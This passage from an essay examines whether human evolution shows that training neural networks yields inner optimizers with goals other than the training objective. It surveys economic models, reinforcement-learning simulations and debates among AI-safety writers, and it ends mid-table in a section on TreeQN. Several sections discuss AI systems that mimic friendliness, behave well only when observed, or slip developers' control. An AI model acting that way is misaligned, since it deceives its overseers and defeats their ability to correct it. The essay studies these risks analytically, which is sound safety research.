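Miconi calculated the reward for his networks himself, so they didn't need a way to evaluate their results. An animal that plans does need some way to tell good results from bad ones, and natural selection had to produce it. In people, it produced many wants, including food, sex, status, company, comfort and children. Few people want their genes to become more common, and for most of history nobody knew that genes existed. Hubinger and colleagues make the claim cautiously, writing that humans tend not to place explicit value on evolution's objective, at least in the sense of caring how frequent their alleles (variants of genes) are in the population.

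The statement that people don't pursue fitness can mean that they don't have fitness as a goal, that in modern conditions they often pass over options that would have given them higher fitness, or that humans do badly overall by the standard of fitness. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a forager who loved food, sex and babies, and never thought about descendants, might still have raised as many children as anyone could.

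### Executing adaptations

In "The Psychological Foundations of Culture" (1992), the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides called organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers' ancestors to reproduce. In the passage, which *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes, they explain that natural selection cannot fit an individual's behaviour to the particular situation it is in. Selection makes traits more or less common according to their average results over many lives. For example, it shaped the human appetite over past generations, but it does not adjust what a person eats at a particular meal.

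Executing an adaptation can involve planning as well as reflexes. Hunger can lead a farmer to work out what to plant for next year. The plan depends on the soil, the weather and the price of seed, but the appetite that motivates it is inherited.

### The difficulty of working out what helps fitness

An animal that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out how everything else affects that goal. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a child with this goal would have to realize that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later before it could learn to avoid doing so. Pain makes this inference unnecessary. They describe goals such as avoiding pain as calculations that evolution has done in advance, which leaves the brain free to work on better plans. They add that early humans could not have inferred the existence of DNA from anything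 they saw or heard, so their genes would have had to specify a model of it. A model of food or pain can be much shorter because it relates directly to sensory input.

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Information, evolution and utility* (2006). In their model, an agent's utility measures how much it wants something. They show that if an agent fully understood how the world works, the best utility function for evolution to give it would count only descendants. But selection can adjust tastes far more easily than it can supply knowledge. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection will favour whichever group leaves more descendants, however complicated the reason. It would be vastly harder for selection to build in an understanding of how vitamin A affects health.

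In the model, an animal has one chance to accept or reject an option, such as a meal. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability *p*, and if it doesn't, with probability *q*. It has only imperfect information about both, from which it forms an estimate *δ* of the difference *p* − *q*. Reproducing is worth 1 to the animal and failing to reproduce is worth 0. Evolution can also attach a utility *y* to eating itself, so the animal eats when *δ* + *y* is greater than 0. The best value of *y* satisfies

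E(*p* − *q* | *δ* = −*y*) = 0

which means that when the animal is undecided, eating and not eating really are equally good on average. Enjoyment of food is useless (*y* = 0) only if the animal's estimates are already right, on average, in the cases where it thinks the two options are equal.

In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal perceives it exactly. *q* is always ⅓, but the animal's impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1. An animal that cares only about reproducing eats when *p* is higher than this impression, and it reproduces 50% of the time. When it thinks the two options are equal, *p* is ½ on average, which is better than ⅓, so it turns down too many meals. The best value of *y* is ⅓. With that much pleasure in eating, the animal reproduces about 52.5% of the time. If it knew the true value of *q*,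 it would reproduce 55.6% of the time, so the pleasure makes up for a little under half of the loss from not knowing *q*.

The utility attached to an action therefore reflects how wrong the animal tends to be in close calls, rather than how valuable the action is, because a little more or less enjoyment changes the decision only when the call is close. An animal that enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it does not need to enjoy courtship for its own sake. Where an animal's own judgement is very unlikely to be reliable, the urge can be almost irresistible, as with blinking or coughing.

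Samuelson and Swinkels also cite an argument about learning by Arthur Robson (2001). An animal has too few descendants in its lifetime to learn from their number which local foods are best, but it eats often enough to learn this quickly if certain nutrients are themselves rewarding.

This line of work offers another explanation for inner conflict, which is commonly attributed to a mismatch between Stone Age minds and the modern world. People find cashews hard to resist on the table and easy to leave in the pantry. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that such temptation could have been useful even in the Stone Age. A hunter may know a lot about the dangers of today's hunt but little about whether a famine is coming. It would then help if food within reach were painful to refuse, while the decision to go hunting depended more on the hunter's own judgement. In *The evolution of decision and experienced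 utility*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) give a similar explanation for another apparent defect, that people choose as if outcomes will satisfy them more than they do. These models show that such tendencies could be useful given certain limits on knowledge, but they can't establish that the tendencies evolved for that reason.

### A search over reward functions

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) used simulations to test whether fitness is a good goal to give a learner. Their outer objective was how much each simulated animal ate in its lifetime, which stood in for reproductive success. The animal learned instead from an inner objective, a reward function that gave it a number at every step. The experimenters searched for the reward function that led to the most eating.

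In their first experiment, the animal lived on a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box held food, but the food escaped unless the animal ate it in the step after opening the box. Open boxes closed at random, after ten steps on average. The experimenters tried 54,000 reward functions, each based on whether the animal was hungry and whether the boxes were open, half-open or closed.

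In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, −0.05 for ordinary hunger and −0.01 for being hungry beside a box that had just opened. Opening an empty box was therefore slightly better than doing nothing. The animal spent the first half of its life playing with the boxes, and when food appeared it already knew how to reach and open them. It ran back and forth between the two, while an animal rewarded only for eating mostly waited near one box. Animals with some other reward functions played even more but often neglected to eat.

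In the second experiment, a simulated bird lived on a 3 × 3 grid of three corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. After the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, but the bird could not see it without going there. The bird planned each move using a model of the world that it built from experience. This model was flawed because it did not account for where the bird had recently looked and kept predicting worms where the bird had found them before.

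| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps (average) |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 60.5 |
| For eating and for doing something not done recently | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward function gave 0.147 for having just eaten and up to 0.989 for an action that the bird had not recently taken in the same place. An action last taken there 50 steps earlier earned 0.989 × (1 − 1/50), or about 0.97, more than six times the reward for eating. The bird therefore kept checking the corridors, even though its model was no better than before.

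Singh and colleagues note that the best reward function can never do worse than the fitness-based one, because the search includes both. The informative result is how much better it does. They chose the novelty reward as a candidate because they expected it to help, and they wrote the bird's planning procedure by hand. The gap between the two rewards also depends on the animal's limitations. In the box world, a simple reward for eating would eventually have led to the best behaviour if the animal had lived long enough to learn it. This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels, whose ideal agent needs no goal except descendants. But having the outer objective as its own goal can seriously handicap a limited learner.

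### Contraception, sugar and sperm donation

A goal that once led reliably to reproduction can stop doing so when conditions change. Contraception, for example, lets people have sex without having children. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued that apes eat and mate from instinct because they cannot reason about genetic fitness. He argued that humans gained this ability but invented condoms rather than starting to eat and mate for the sake of fitness.

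People's use of contraception is strong evidence about their motives, but weaker evidence that contraception lowers fitness. Couples who space their births may raise more healthy children than couples who do not. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) claims that people used something like condoms at least 5,000 years ago and that many premodern peoples knew herbal methods. Modern methods are far more reliable, so people can now have sex for decades and remain childless. Someone who could comfortably raise four children but has none has chosen lower fitness, unless they use the time or money to help relatives raise more children.

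The human taste for sweetness is better evidence that our motives differ from genetic fitness than that our choices reduce it. A liking for sweetness presumably led our ancestors to ripe fruit and other sources of energy. People now buy artificially sweetened drinks because they provide the taste without the energy, so people clearly want the taste for its own sake. Eating too much sugar can cause serious disease, but much of the harm comes after people have had their children, so it may reduce fitness only slightly even when it badly damages health.

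Sperm donation comes closest to isolating the desire to spread one's genes. A man who raises two children can have ten more through donation, and other people will raise them. One commenter on Cannell's post observed that most people who know this still do not donate, and that if human goals matched fitness more closely, men might pay their life savings to do so. In practice, clinics often pay donors. Some men may want to spread their genes but feel uneasy about having children they will never meet, so the evidence does not rule out a weak desire to spread one's genes. But it suggests that people who want children usually want to raise them.

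Another commenter put the world average at 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 or so that keeps a population stable, and noted that many developed countries are below that level. At 1.4 children per woman, each generation would be about two-thirds the size of the one before. But a low average does not by itself mean that anyone's genes are becoming less common relative to other people's. If every couple in a country had one child, the population would halve in a generation, yet family size would not give any gene an advantage over another. Low fertility is evidence of low fitness only when we compare people with others who have more children, or with the number they could have had themselves. Many people in rich countries could afford more children than they have, which supports the claim about choices.

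### Human numbers and the wish for children

Cannell rejected the claim about results. He wrote that if a typical species of great ape scores 1 for its success in replicating its genes, humans score more than 10,000. He also argued that many people have wanted something very close to fitness, citing the ancient ideal "be fruitful and multiply" and noble families' intense concern with bloodlines. Inclusive fitness has been a scientific concept only since 1964, so he thought it absurd to require an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin to have had that concept in mind.

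Critics replied that Cannell had chosen the wrong measure. Natural selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species grows. One commenter described a gene that, like selfishness in Gardner's example, helps its carriers reproduce but lowers everyone's reproduction as it spreads. It takes over the population even if the species dies out as a result. Another commenter, who doubted the critics' measure, objected that a gene could score perfectly on it by cutting a population from a million to ten, if all ten survivors carried it. Cannell argued that selection at larger scales, such as among groups, works against such genes.

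The critics are right about what selection usually does within a species, and selection can produce the shrinking population that the second commenter found absurd. A species' abundance is also a poor guide to its members' goals. As another participant noted, cattle have a greater total body mass than humans, but only because people breed them for food, so their abundance is not evidence that cows try to spread their genes.

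Cannell also argued that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we should expect to find traces of extinct civilizations built by other animals. He acknowledged that people could not be here to discuss the matter if their own ancestors had died out. A commenter pointed out that we would also expect to find no ruins if human-level intelligence were rare. We know of only one such species, so we can infer little from history about how often they fail.

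Cannell's main point still holds against the claim that humans have been an evolutionary failure. There are billions of people, and most societies have valued children. His evidence about motives is weaker. The desire for children and a successful family is a close substitute for fitness, probably the closest that people commonly have, but people can satisfy it by adopting a child, which does nothing for the parents' genes unless the child is a relative. Nor does it make many men want to donate sperm.

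### A measure or a target

Kaj Sotala stated a different objection in the title of a 2023 post, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. In the insects whose average wing length rose by 1.5 mm in one generation, selection favoured long wings, and the numbers of offspring measured how strongly. One could likewise say that selection favoured hunger, lust and affection for children in our ancestors' environments. People still have those traits, so on this view there is no further goal that they have abandoned.

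Biological theory gives this view some support. A paper on *concepts of fitness and selection* compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. According to the paper, this is why one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

Sotala's title, which denies that fitness is a target, is a good answer to anyone who thinks that evolution had a goal that people failed to meet. But whether or not we call fitness a target, human motives differ from it. Biologists can use fitness to predict which traits will spread, while people choose their actions by other standards. Sotala's objection also creates a problem for Cannell, because if fitness is not a target, a large population cannot count as hitting it.

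### Pain as a check on learning

Evolution did not leave the brain entirely free to pursue its nearer goals. Gwern Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that many systems combine a slow but reliable outer test with a fast but fallible inner learner. A company can plan by whatever internal measures it likes, but it goes bankrupt if its plans keep losing money. Bankruptcy provides little information to learn from, because it is a single outcome of millions of decisions. Death and failure to reproduce have the same drawback. Branwen suggests that pain connects the outer test to the inner learner. It gives the brain constant information about damage to the body, which the brain cannot simply decide to ignore.

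People who feel little or no pain show why a milder signal might not be enough. Members of the Marsili family, who have a mutation that dulls pain, feel it only briefly and often break bones. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with different mutations, regularly burned or cut herself doing housework and delayed treatment for a damaged hip until it was almost too late.

Paul Brand spent years trying to develop an artificial substitute for pain for patients who had lost feeling through leprosy or diabetes. Computerized gloves and socks measured heat and pressure and warned the patients of danger. The patients understood the warnings but ignored them when stopping was inconvenient. When the designers added electric shocks, some patients switched the system off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. Branwen concludes that pain has to be unpleasant and hard to turn off because people plan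 too unreliably to do without it. People can still act despite pain when they have a good enough reason, as when they accept an injection.

Pain is another nearer goal, one that the brain has trouble overriding. This description is more accurate than Branwen's, which calls pain an outer test. Pain tracks damage to the body, which is related to fitness but not identical to it. Chronic pain can continue when there is no injury left to protect, and childbirth hurts although it produces a descendant. Contraception causes no comparable pain, even though it prevents reproduction. Some people grieve over not having children, but many others are content without them.

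Where no such signal exists, the only correction is natural selection. Cannell expected that if other mechanisms failed too often, genes for consciously wanting descendants would become more common. Suppose that 1% of a population has four children per couple, the rest have 1.6, everyone marries within their own group and all children grow up to want as many children as their parents had. The first group doubles in each generation while the other shrinks by a fifth, so after five generations they are about equal in size. Even in this extreme case the correction takes more than a century, whereas a person learns from a burn in under a second. Real change would probably be much slower, because children often want different things from their parents and people leave communities with large families.

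## What evolution does and does not show about trained networks

Natural selection gave people wants that once led reliably to descendants, and it corrects those wants only slowly when they stop doing so. Many writers on AI safety see a warning about neural networks in this history. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured organisms that reproduced, and some of the organisms it produced can plan.
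2. At least one of these planners, the human being, has goals other than reproductive success.
3. As living conditions changed, people's choices moved further from what would have spread their genes.
4. Training a neural network resembles natural selection in the relevant respects.
5. Training may therefore produce a network that plans towards a goal different from the outer objective, and the two may move further apart in new conditions.

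The "may" in the conclusion could mean that such a network can arise, that it is likely to arise, or, in the strongest version, that it will arise by default unless people find and apply some way to prevent it. A single house fire proves that houses can burn down, but we can't learn much from it about how many do, and it doesn't prove that every house will burn unless the owner takes special measures.

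Hubinger and colleagues called the comparison only "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and relied on other arguments, such as their model of how an outer optimizer divides its bits. As an existence proof, the human case refutes the claim that selecting for an outcome must produce a system whose goal is that outcome. It is weaker evidence against the same claim made only about reinforcement learning, because evolution is not reinforcement learning.

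### The case for the default

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of MIRI, reach a far stronger conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. The chapter on goals is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, identifies the comparison with natural selection as the chapter's main argument. The argument is that evolution selected people purely for reproduction, yet people happily use condoms, so there is no reason to expect training a language model to go any better.

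In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect the same trouble from gradient descent. *Why does gradient descent matter?* describes the result of training a system to do something new as a "mostly-working answer" that no engineer chose and that a simple optimizer found by adjusting a hundred billion numbers. Greater intelligence then makes the problem worse, in their view, because a smarter system has more options, as people did once they had contraception. *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, a critical review, treats this argument as the core of the book.

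Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect artificial systems to end up with the same goals as people. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they suggest that empathy began as a shortcut. Early primates needed to predict one another, and because their brains were alike, each could use its own as a template. This would explain why people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. Gradient descent cannot use this shortcut, because a network starts without toes, pain or a humanlike brain. Expecting a trained network to be kind, they say, is like having seen only human arms and expecting a robot arm to be soft and full of blood.

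They therefore treat training as similar to evolution when they argue that a system's goals need not match what it was selected for, and as different when they argue that those goals will probably not include kindness. The two positions are consistent. But the more differences they list between training and evolution, the less we can infer from the human case about how often training will go wrong, or how badly.

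Others object that evolution never wanted anything, so people cannot have disappointed it. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares agrees that evolution cannot want anything, but replies that this is "not exactly making the situation any better". He suggests that parents' love does not depend on what selection favoured, since they would probably go on loving their children even if the children somehow gave up their genomes.

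Kaj Sotala, who holds that people still have the traits that selection favoured, drew the opposite lesson. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* concludes that, as far as the analogy holds, AI systems should be much more likely to do what they were selected for. But a trait can persist after it stops producing the result that made it useful, as the taste for sweetness has. A network that learns to give answers human raters like could keep doing so in a field where the raters can no longer recognize a good answer. This would not reassure its developers, because they wanted good answers.

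### The genome's narrow channel

Natural selection changes genomes, while gradient descent changes the network itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the capacities of genomes and networks in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four kinds of base, so each can store 2 bits and the whole genome can store about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Much of that is repetitive. An adult brain, by common estimates, has around 100 trillion connections, or roughly 17,000 for every bit in the genome. The genome therefore cannot list an adult brain's connections and has to specify how a brain grows and learns instead.

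Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and gradient descent adjusts all of them. At two bytes per weight, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the capacity of the human genome. Gradient descent also learns faster than natural selection. If one in eight offspring survives to reproduce, selection supplies 3 bits of information per generation. For each batch of text, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it can learn much more from a thousand batches than natural selection encodes in a thousand generations.

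A contributor to the discussion *Natural selection vs gradient descent* suggested that, where minds are concerned, evolution resembles gradient descent on hyperparameters, the settings that engineers usually choose before training, such as the number of layers in a network. Evolutionary psychologists such as Tooby and Cosmides think the genome encodes much more specific mental machinery, in which case evolution would look more like a process that designs minds directly. The figures above do not settle this dispute, because six billion bits are far too few to specify every connection but could encode a great many particular drives.

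Yudkowsky and Soares think the genome's limited capacity helped to make people kind. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A genome has no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, and a few genes that make someone a real friend are a simpler way to produce the same appearance. Gradient descent can fit an enormous number of conversational patterns into a network, so real friendliness is less necessary. They add that a system can predict what friendly people will say without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk.

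Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who has written several critiques of the evolutionary argument, sees the difference as an advantage for developers. A reader of his *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* summarizes his view as being that training exposes modern systems directly to human values, whereas our ancestors never encountered the concept of genetic fitness. A larger capacity is compatible with both expectations, because a network that can hold a detailed understanding of what people value can also hold detailed rules for appearing to share those values.

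The wide channel may also make training less likely to produce an optimizer. In the earlier example of Hubinger and colleagues' model, an inner optimizer doubles the total for each of 200 situations when the outer optimizer has 10,000 bits to use. With 1,000,000 bits, the best inner optimizer raises the total by only 1%, from 5,000 to 5,050. An outer optimizer with plenty of capacity can tune heuristics for each situation, so it gains little from adding a search. The genome's small capacity may be one reason evolution produced animals that learn and plan, and networks are less limited in this way.

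Yudkowsky and Soares's own description of language models from 2024 fits this. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with about four operations that must run in sequence, so it performs at most about 500 sequential steps for each token (piece of text) it produces. Their "wild guess" was that such a model is an enormous, well-coordinated collection of fairly shallow patterns, plus some deeper structures. They added that models can carry out longer calculations by writing out their reasoning and reading it back, and that the systems of August 2025 already seemed less shallow.

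Natural selection is less constrained than gradient descent in one respect, because it can produce entirely different ways of building an organism, while gradient descent sets the parameters of a network whose structure engineers have fixed.

### Evolution or a single lifetime

Pope's best-known essay on the subject, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), concerns the "sharp left turn", a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities that existing safety methods would not keep up with. People who expect this jump often point out that human abilities grew explosively while human genes changed little. The essay argues that this growth happened for reasons that do not apply to AI. It won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest. As *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* points out, the essay claims only that human history supports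 neither side, not that it supports optimism.

According to Pope, animals in most species learn throughout their lives, but almost all of that learning disappears when they die, and only the genome carries information forward. Even if a human brain makes only two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution updates the genome only once. Culture let people pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers have no similar store of lost learning to recover, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of training millions of small ones and discarding what those have learned.

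Critics think Pope exaggerates how much other animals lose between generations. Many animals learn by imitation, and beavers inherit dams that earlier generations built. But this criticism applies to Pope's argument about how fast abilities grew, not to the separate argument about goals.

Pope objects to the usual story that evolution trained people in one environment and they now behave differently in another, because a person who grows up today learned nothing in the Stone Age. Ancient and modern people come from two different "training runs", each of which started with a new brain. The agent that learned to find red doors and then entered a maze with blue ones, by contrast, used the same weights in both mazes.

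This objection is good for values that people learned, but weaker for those they inherited. People do not have to learn a liking for sweetness from modern food. Selection shaped that liking in one environment, and it now operates in another, much as the maze agent's weights do. Contraception is a mixed case, since sexual desire is largely inherited but people's views on family size depend heavily on the society they grew up in.

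According to Pope, developers would repeat evolution's failure in the same way only if they created an obvious inner optimizer with a training signal that leaves out human values, gave it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He compares expecting the same failure from developers who don't do this to expecting all cars to explode because one manufacturer used landmines as hubcaps. He also points to experiments with Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning in which the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer loop. Later researchers obtained about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner computation.

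Models that reason at great length on a hard problem only partly meet Pope's conditions, although one reader of the list thought they now come close. Developers train these models on the results of their reasoning and can read at least some of it, so the reasoning is not wholly unsupervised. But the conditions describe how evolution failed, and a developer who avoids them might still fail in some other way.

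If evolution is the wrong comparison, learning within a lifetime may be a better one. Steven Byrnes proposed this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's. In his version, the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, and the programmers take the place of evolution.

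| In machine learning | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | No close counterpart | Genome |
| Training | Selection over many generations | Learning from birth to adulthood |
| Loss or reward | Inclusive fitness | Pain, pleasure and errors of prediction |
| Trained network | Brain with its inborn drives and ability to learn | An adult's knowledge, habits and values |

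Byrnes argued against the forecast that programmers would write an outer search that finds an inner algorithm, that the search would do most of the design work, and that the inner algorithm would be intelligent without further help from the search. He expected at least one of these three conditions not to hold. Automated search, he argued, is best at finding algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to design, such as a program that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles, so people will probably go on designing them. The simulations by Chalmers and Miconi support his argument, since in both cases a person chose the form of the learning rule and evolution adjusted numbers within it.

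Byrnes admitted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, does something like learning as information passes through its 96 layers, and that an automated search produced this ability. He did not think this kind of learning would be enough for AGI. His forecast, right or wrong, does not settle whether an ordinary trained network contains a search, because a search can be far simpler than general intelligence.

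Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who has worked with Pope, extended the comparison with lifetime learning. A genome cannot describe a particular person's sister, yet many people come to care about their sisters for their own sake. Some process in the brain must turn crude rewards into such attachments. Pope planned to work out how values form during a life and then recreate the important part of that process in an AI. In *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe to ever generate human values*, Turner explains that neither he nor Pope wants to imitate evolution and hope that human values come out. Supporters of this approach also argue that a learning system can come to value those with much less power, since parents care for helpless infants and some people care deeply about animals.

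Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the effects of upbringing and culture on people depend on the details of the human brain, and that another species would have reacted differently to the same events, so nobody can "raise the AI like a child" and count on the usual result. Turner and Pope's project tries to find out which of those details matter, so the reply is more a reason to expect the project to be hard than to think it impossible.

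Lifetime learning also leaves a gap between the training signal and the resulting goals. In this comparison, the brain's rewards correspond to the outer objective, but adults do not simply want as much reward as possible. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them intense pleasure if it also killed someone they loved. Developers might welcome a gap like that, since love for a person seems better than a craving for reward, but they would still have trained for one thing and got another. Byrnes himself expected "very difficult inner alignment problems" whether AI development turned out to resemble evolution or lifetime learning. Pope writes in a footnote that lifetime learning is much more informative than evolution, but not necessarily very informative.

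In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Buckman defends the older comparison between training and evolution. He observes that deep learning has separate phases of training and use, whereas people learn all the time, and that training a broadly capable model takes an entire internet's worth of text. In these respects training looks more like evolution, but it also adjusts individual connections directly, which looks more like learning during a person's lifetime. Training doesn't match either process closely enough for us to apply predictions from one to the other without further evidence.

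### Selection with a breeder

Natural selection cannot act on situations that have not yet occurred. Our ancestors' environment contained no ice cream, Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, so evolution could not select against a taste for it. Developers, by contrast, can penalize a model for behaviour they dislike. If they suspect that a maze agent has learned to look for red things, they can add blue doors and red furniture to the mazes and train it again. The equivalent in evolution would have required foragers to live among contraceptives for many generations. A commenter on *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution* notes that selection normally needs thousands of years to produce a noticeable new trait in a mammal.

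For this reason, several critics prefer to compare training to animal breeding. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* bases its reply to Yudkowsky and Soares on this comparison. A dog breeder who wants gentle dogs can test each litter, choose the gentlest as parents and abandon a line that turns out vicious. Paul Christiano also considered breeding the better comparison. He thought people bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the range of present human behaviour. If the cleverest of them kept careful control of the process, he thought, it might not break down until abilities far exceeded those of people today. A reader of *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* adds that breeding need not reproduce human traits that would be dangerous in an AI, such as ambition and the urge to dominate.

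Breeders select mostly on behaviour. If the owner watches every test, a dog that is gentle only when its owner is watching will do as well as a dog that likes people. Developers have an advantage over breeders because they can examine every weight in a network, but they also have to recognize a goal in them. Choosing better data has a similar limit. Adding blue doors to the training data corrects a mistake about colour, but somebody has to think of varying the colour. If every door in training was also the tallest object in the maze, the agent might learn to seek height, and nobody would notice until it encountered another tall object, such as a cupboard.

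Developers can inspect networks, retrain them and choose their training data, which makes a mismatch less likely than it was for evolution. How much less likely depends on how well these methods work, and developers can find that out only by trying them on networks. One reader of the supplement to the book's fourth chapter complained that it did not answer Christiano's argument from breeding. If Yudkowsky and Soares answered that a more intelligent system has options its trainers never tested, that would be a reason to expect breeding to fail eventually, but Christiano's argument is about how soon it would fail.

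### A sample of one

Only one species has developed science and contraception, so the human case is a single observation. Suppose we start by treating every rate of mismatch from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, and then observe one mismatch in one trial. The probability that the true rate is below *r* is then *r*², so there is a 25% chance that mismatches occur less than half the time, but only a 1% chance that they occur less than a tenth of the time. The human case is therefore some evidence against very low rates, if it is a fair sample of the cases that interest us.

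The comparison with evolution may not be fair, because trained networks might have a quite different rate of mismatch. Most of the objections above make this point. Writers also chose the human example because it contains a striking mismatch, although Jacob Cannell, as described earlier, denies that it contains one when judged by the size of the human population.

In *Biomimetic alignment*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggests a much larger sample: the animals whose brains natural selection has aligned with their genes over 540 million years. In most cases, the animal's behaviour serves its genes well. However, the cases are not independent, because animals inherit much of their nervous systems from common ancestors. The animals are good evidence about goals in familiar conditions, but hardly any can invent new ways to satisfy their desires, so they are poor evidence about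 what happens when a planner acquires many new options.

Yudkowsky and Soares stress the role of chance in evolution and think it would almost certainly give different results if it started again from about the level of jellyfish. This supports their case against expecting kindness from AI. It also means that a second run might have produced intelligent animals with a stronger or weaker attachment to their own descendants.

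Some critics doubt that the comparison counts as evidence about AI. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack M. Davis, the pessimist Doomimir promises empirical evidence and then brings up human evolution. His opponent Simplicia complains that she had hoped for research on gradient descent. Others ask what else the comparison has predicted, since it does not help engineers choose between training algorithms. Supporters can name a few parallels, such as the arms races between attackers and defenders in nature and in attempts to fool neural networks. These are loose resemblances that people noticed afterwards, and they add little to the case for expecting a mismatch of goals.

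### Which conclusions the premises can support

Natural selection produced people, who can plan, so it is reasonable to ask whether gradient descent can produce planners too. The human example does not make this likely, since natural selection also produced vast numbers of plants and bacteria that do not plan. Writers who expect inner optimizers now tend to give reasons that do not depend on evolution. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) call inner optimizers "likely in capable systems" in *Institutional AI*, a proposal for governing groups of AI agents. They argue that training favours compact solutions, varied environments favour procedures that adapt, and some tasks require planning. These reasons are close to those Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019, when they concluded only that some systems might be optimizers, and the same doubts apply.

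Human goals differ from fitness, which proves that selecting for an outcome doesn't guarantee a system that wants it. Whether a similar mismatch is likely in a network depends on what caused it in people. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, evolution gives animals substitute goals because they understand too little about what helps them reproduce. A network that understands its task well has less need for substitutes. But knowledge does not rule them out. If every door in a maze is red, an agent can earn full reward by seeking red things, even if it knows everything about doors. The human case therefore gives some support to the claim that a mismatch is likely, at least when different goals fit the training data equally well.

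Contraception and artificial sweeteners are evidence that a mismatch can grow when a planner gains new options, but not that it will become extreme. Many people who could avoid having children still want them. However, an AI much more powerful than its developers might do serious harm even if its goals differed only moderately from theirs.

The argument depends most on the premise that training resembles natural selection. Both processes keep whatever produces good results without specifying how, which is enough to make a mismatch in trained networks a real possibility. Concluding that a mismatch is likely would also require the two processes to be similar in how much information they store, whether they shape a system directly or through a further process of learning, and whether anyone supervises them. They differ in all of these. Concluding that a mismatch is the default would also require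 knowing that inspection, retraining and careful choice of data will fail. Human evolution involved none of these methods, so it provides no evidence about whether they work.

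## Inner optimizers in deep learning and the problem of design

Evidence about what training produces has to come from trained networks. Some networks certainly contain an inner optimizer, because engineers built one in. These networks show that a search can work inside a trained system, but not that training would have produced the search by itself. In other cases engineers did less to create the inner optimizer, so it helps to sort the cases by degree of design, meaning how much people did to put the inner optimizer there.

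| Degree of design | What people arrange | What training supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in | The search procedure | The knowledge that the search uses | AlphaZero |
| Demanded | Tasks on which only a learner does well | A way of learning | RL² |
| Permitted | A task where planning helps, and a network with room to plan | A planner, if one develops | Networks trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle |
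| Unsought | Training for some other purpose | Whatever computation works | Possibly language models |

### Searches that engineers wrote

AlphaZero is DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A separate procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these numbers to decide which continuations to explore, and then picks a move. Hubinger and colleagues describe the combination as a hard-coded search with learned heuristics, since programmers wrote the search procedure and the network learned in training to evaluate positions.

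Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, put the search inside the network. They started from DQN, a standard design in which a network looks at the screen of a video game and estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. TreeQN reaches its estimates through a small tree of imagined futures:

1. An encoder turns the screen into a list of numbers, called a state.
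2. A transition function predicts the next state for every action, then does the same from each of those states, down to a fixed depth.
3. A reward function predicts the immediate reward at every step.
4. A value function estimates how much reward will follow the states at the bottom of the tree.
5. A backup step carries the totals up to the first action.

As an invented example, suppose there are two actions and the tree is two steps deep. Each step into the future multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

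| First action | Its reward | Second action | Its reward | Value of final state | Worth of second action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
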